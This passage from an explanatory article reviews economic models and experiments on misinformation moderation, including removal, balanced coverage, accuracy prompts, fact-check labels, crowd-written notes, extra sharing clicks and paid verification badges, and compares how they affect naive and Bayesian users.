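| Removing misinformation | harmful | helpful |
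| Balancing coverage | helpful, unless there is too much misinformation | helpful |
| Accuracy prompts | no effect | can help or harm |

Removal harms Bayesian users in this model because they can see that a regulator removes articles but can't see which side the articles supported, and they know that the regulator may be wrong about the vaccine. Ruth and Tom can each suppose that it removed articles on their own side. In the approval model, by contrast, the regulator never removes a truthful article, and everyone knows this. Whether removal works may therefore depend on how much people trust the regulator.

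Openness matters for moderators too. Kominers and Shapiro, in *Content Moderation with Opaque Policies*, find that a moderator with clear rules can improve outcomes by blocking false or harmful messages. If the rules are opaque, people may not trust the moderator, and it can guarantee an improvement only by blocking messages that enable harmful acts, such as instructions for making a weapon, which are dangerous whatever the reader thinks of the moderator.

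Balanced coverage makes it less likely that nearly all misinformation supports one side. This always helps naive users, because the ordinary articles then decide the majority. It may not help Bayesian users. Suppose a vaccine is unsafe, and there are 60 ordinary articles, which are right only 60 per cent of the time, and 40 false articles, which split evenly. Then 56 articles would say "unsafe". A safe vaccine could produce the same count, from 24 ordinary articles and 32 false ones, so Bayesian users on the two sides could still disagree.

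Accuracy prompts give Bayesian users no new information. They make naive users more sceptical, which can do harm if much of the misinformation supports a true conclusion. For example, if many articles exaggerate the benefits of a safe vaccine, people who discount them may end up believing that the vaccine is unsafe. In simulations, prompts helped people learn the truth in 7.8 per cent of cases, hindered them in 3.8 per cent and made no difference in 88.4 per cent.

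Real people seem to be a mixture of the two types. Pogorelskiy and Shum's participants took shared signals at face value, like naive users. But over a third of those who saw only "FALSE" stamps drew a conclusion from a missing stamp, which a fully naive user would not do.

### When moderation changes what people produce

Moderation can also affect how much effort people put into their posts. In *Moderating Content-Hosting Platforms* (Ng and Taylor, 2025), a sender shows she is truthful by making an effort, such as producing a carefully documented video. Without moderation, convincing anyone would take too much effort, so communication fails. Moderation makes effort a stronger sign of truthfulness, so senders need less effort to be believed, but their posts then become less engaging.

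Ng and Taylor conclude that society may be best off with limited moderation, because moderation discourages effort. They also conclude that platforms often have an incentive to allow too much false content. In the approval model, however, a moderate amount of removal can be the worst choice, because it makes misinformation more trusted without removing enough of it.

Forcing a platform to label content accurately can also harm its users. *Selling Certification, Content Moderation, and Attention* (Bar-Isaac, Deb and Mitchell, 2025) studies a platform that knows which content is good and sells both views and badges of quality. X, for example, began charging for verified status in November 2022. Suppose an amateur has made a good video about vaccines, but would pay only 2 for an audience that costs the platform 3 to find. If badges must be accurate, the platform would lose 1 by showing the video,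 so it doesn't show it. If badges can be looser, the platform can give the same one to the amateur and to a bad provider, who pays to benefit from the amateur's credibility. If this earns the platform more than 1, it shows both.

When a platform sells badges, viewers see more bad content, but also some good content they would otherwise have missed. Bar-Isaac and colleagues find that either effect can be larger, so a ban on selling badges may help or harm viewers. The bad provider in this model profits from a kind of implied truth that the platform creates deliberately.

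### What prompts, labels, notes and extra clicks do

To find a harmful middle range, researchers would need to vary a measure's strength and record what happens to the stories it misses. Most of the experiments and field studies described here compare using a measure with using none.

| Measure | What it mainly changes | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompts | attention to one's own beliefs | prompt or no prompt |
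| Labels and fact-checks | belief and the risk to reputation | labels on none, half or three quarters of false headlines |
| Crowd-written notes | belief and the risk to reputation | posts with notes and estimates of their spread without them |
| Extra clicks | the cost of sharing | successive clicks |

**Accuracy prompts** should work best on stories that people already doubt. In the approval model, a Ruth who forgets about accuracy expects to gain 0.25 from the approval of other Ruths. A prompt reduces this gain to 0.11, but she still shares the "unsafe" article. If only a quarter of the outlet's articles were truthful, the same prompt would stop her. This fits the earlier finding that prompts reduced sharing most for the least plausible headlines. Messages to Twitter users also improved the quality of the sources they shared, but Mostagir and Siderius note that replications have raised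 doubts about the size of the effect. A prompt does not mark any story as checked, so there is no obvious way for it to create an implied truth effect.

**Labels and fact-checks** can reduce sharing even when they barely change belief. In the Twitter experiment by Guriev and colleagues, concern for reputation and the effort of dealing with fact-checks explained most of the reduction. Labels also have the best-documented side effect. In experiments by Pennycook and colleagues, labelling half or three quarters of the false headlines had a net benefit. They calculated that labelling a smaller share could do net harm, but did not observe this directly.

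Delays in tagging may matter as much as the share of stories tagged. According to a leaked email from 2017, Facebook took over three days to tag a story after fact-checkers had disputed it. Until then, the story circulated untagged alongside tagged ones.

**Crowd-written notes** have become more important as platforms have cut back on professional fact-checking. According to Stanford Ethics in Society, X made this shift after Elon Musk bought it in 2022, and Meta announced a similar change in January 2025. The 2025 study of notes on X found that they considerably reduced engagement with the posts that received them. It does not show whether people became more willing to share false posts that had no notes. X could test this by varying how many notes it displays on different topics and tracking the posts that have none.

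**Extra clicks** make sharing harder without giving people any information about the story, so they should not make other stories look truer. In the Facebook experiment by Henry and colleagues, sharing fell with each additional click, and there was no sign that an intermediate number of clicks did harm.

The models make different predictions about which stories extra clicks would stop. In the approval model, extra clicks stop doubtful stories first. If they reduced the gain from sharing by 0.12, the Ruths would stop sharing the "unsafe" article among themselves. If half of the outlet's articles were truthful, the article would still spread to everyone in a mixed network, because even Tom gains 0.17 by sharing it.

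In Hsu and colleagues' voting model, requiring extra clicks to share a story can favour its less credible version. For the earlier report of 2 in a network with a connectivity of 1,000, suppose the effort of sharing rises from 1 to 2.1. The fully credible version, which had reached half the population, now reaches nobody, because no reader gains more than 2 by sharing it. The version with credibility ½ still reaches about 13 per cent, down from 58, because a few committed readers find sharing it worth the effort. A field test should therefore record which stories disappear and who continues to share, as well as the total number of shares.

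There is less direct evidence on measures that change the audience. *Can Randomness Fix Social Media?*, from the ROC HCI research group at the University of Rochester, reports that more randomness in feeds exposed users to a broader range of views and made them more open to disagreement. To test the approval model's discipline effect, researchers would need to measure whether people share fewer doubtful stories once they know critics will see them.
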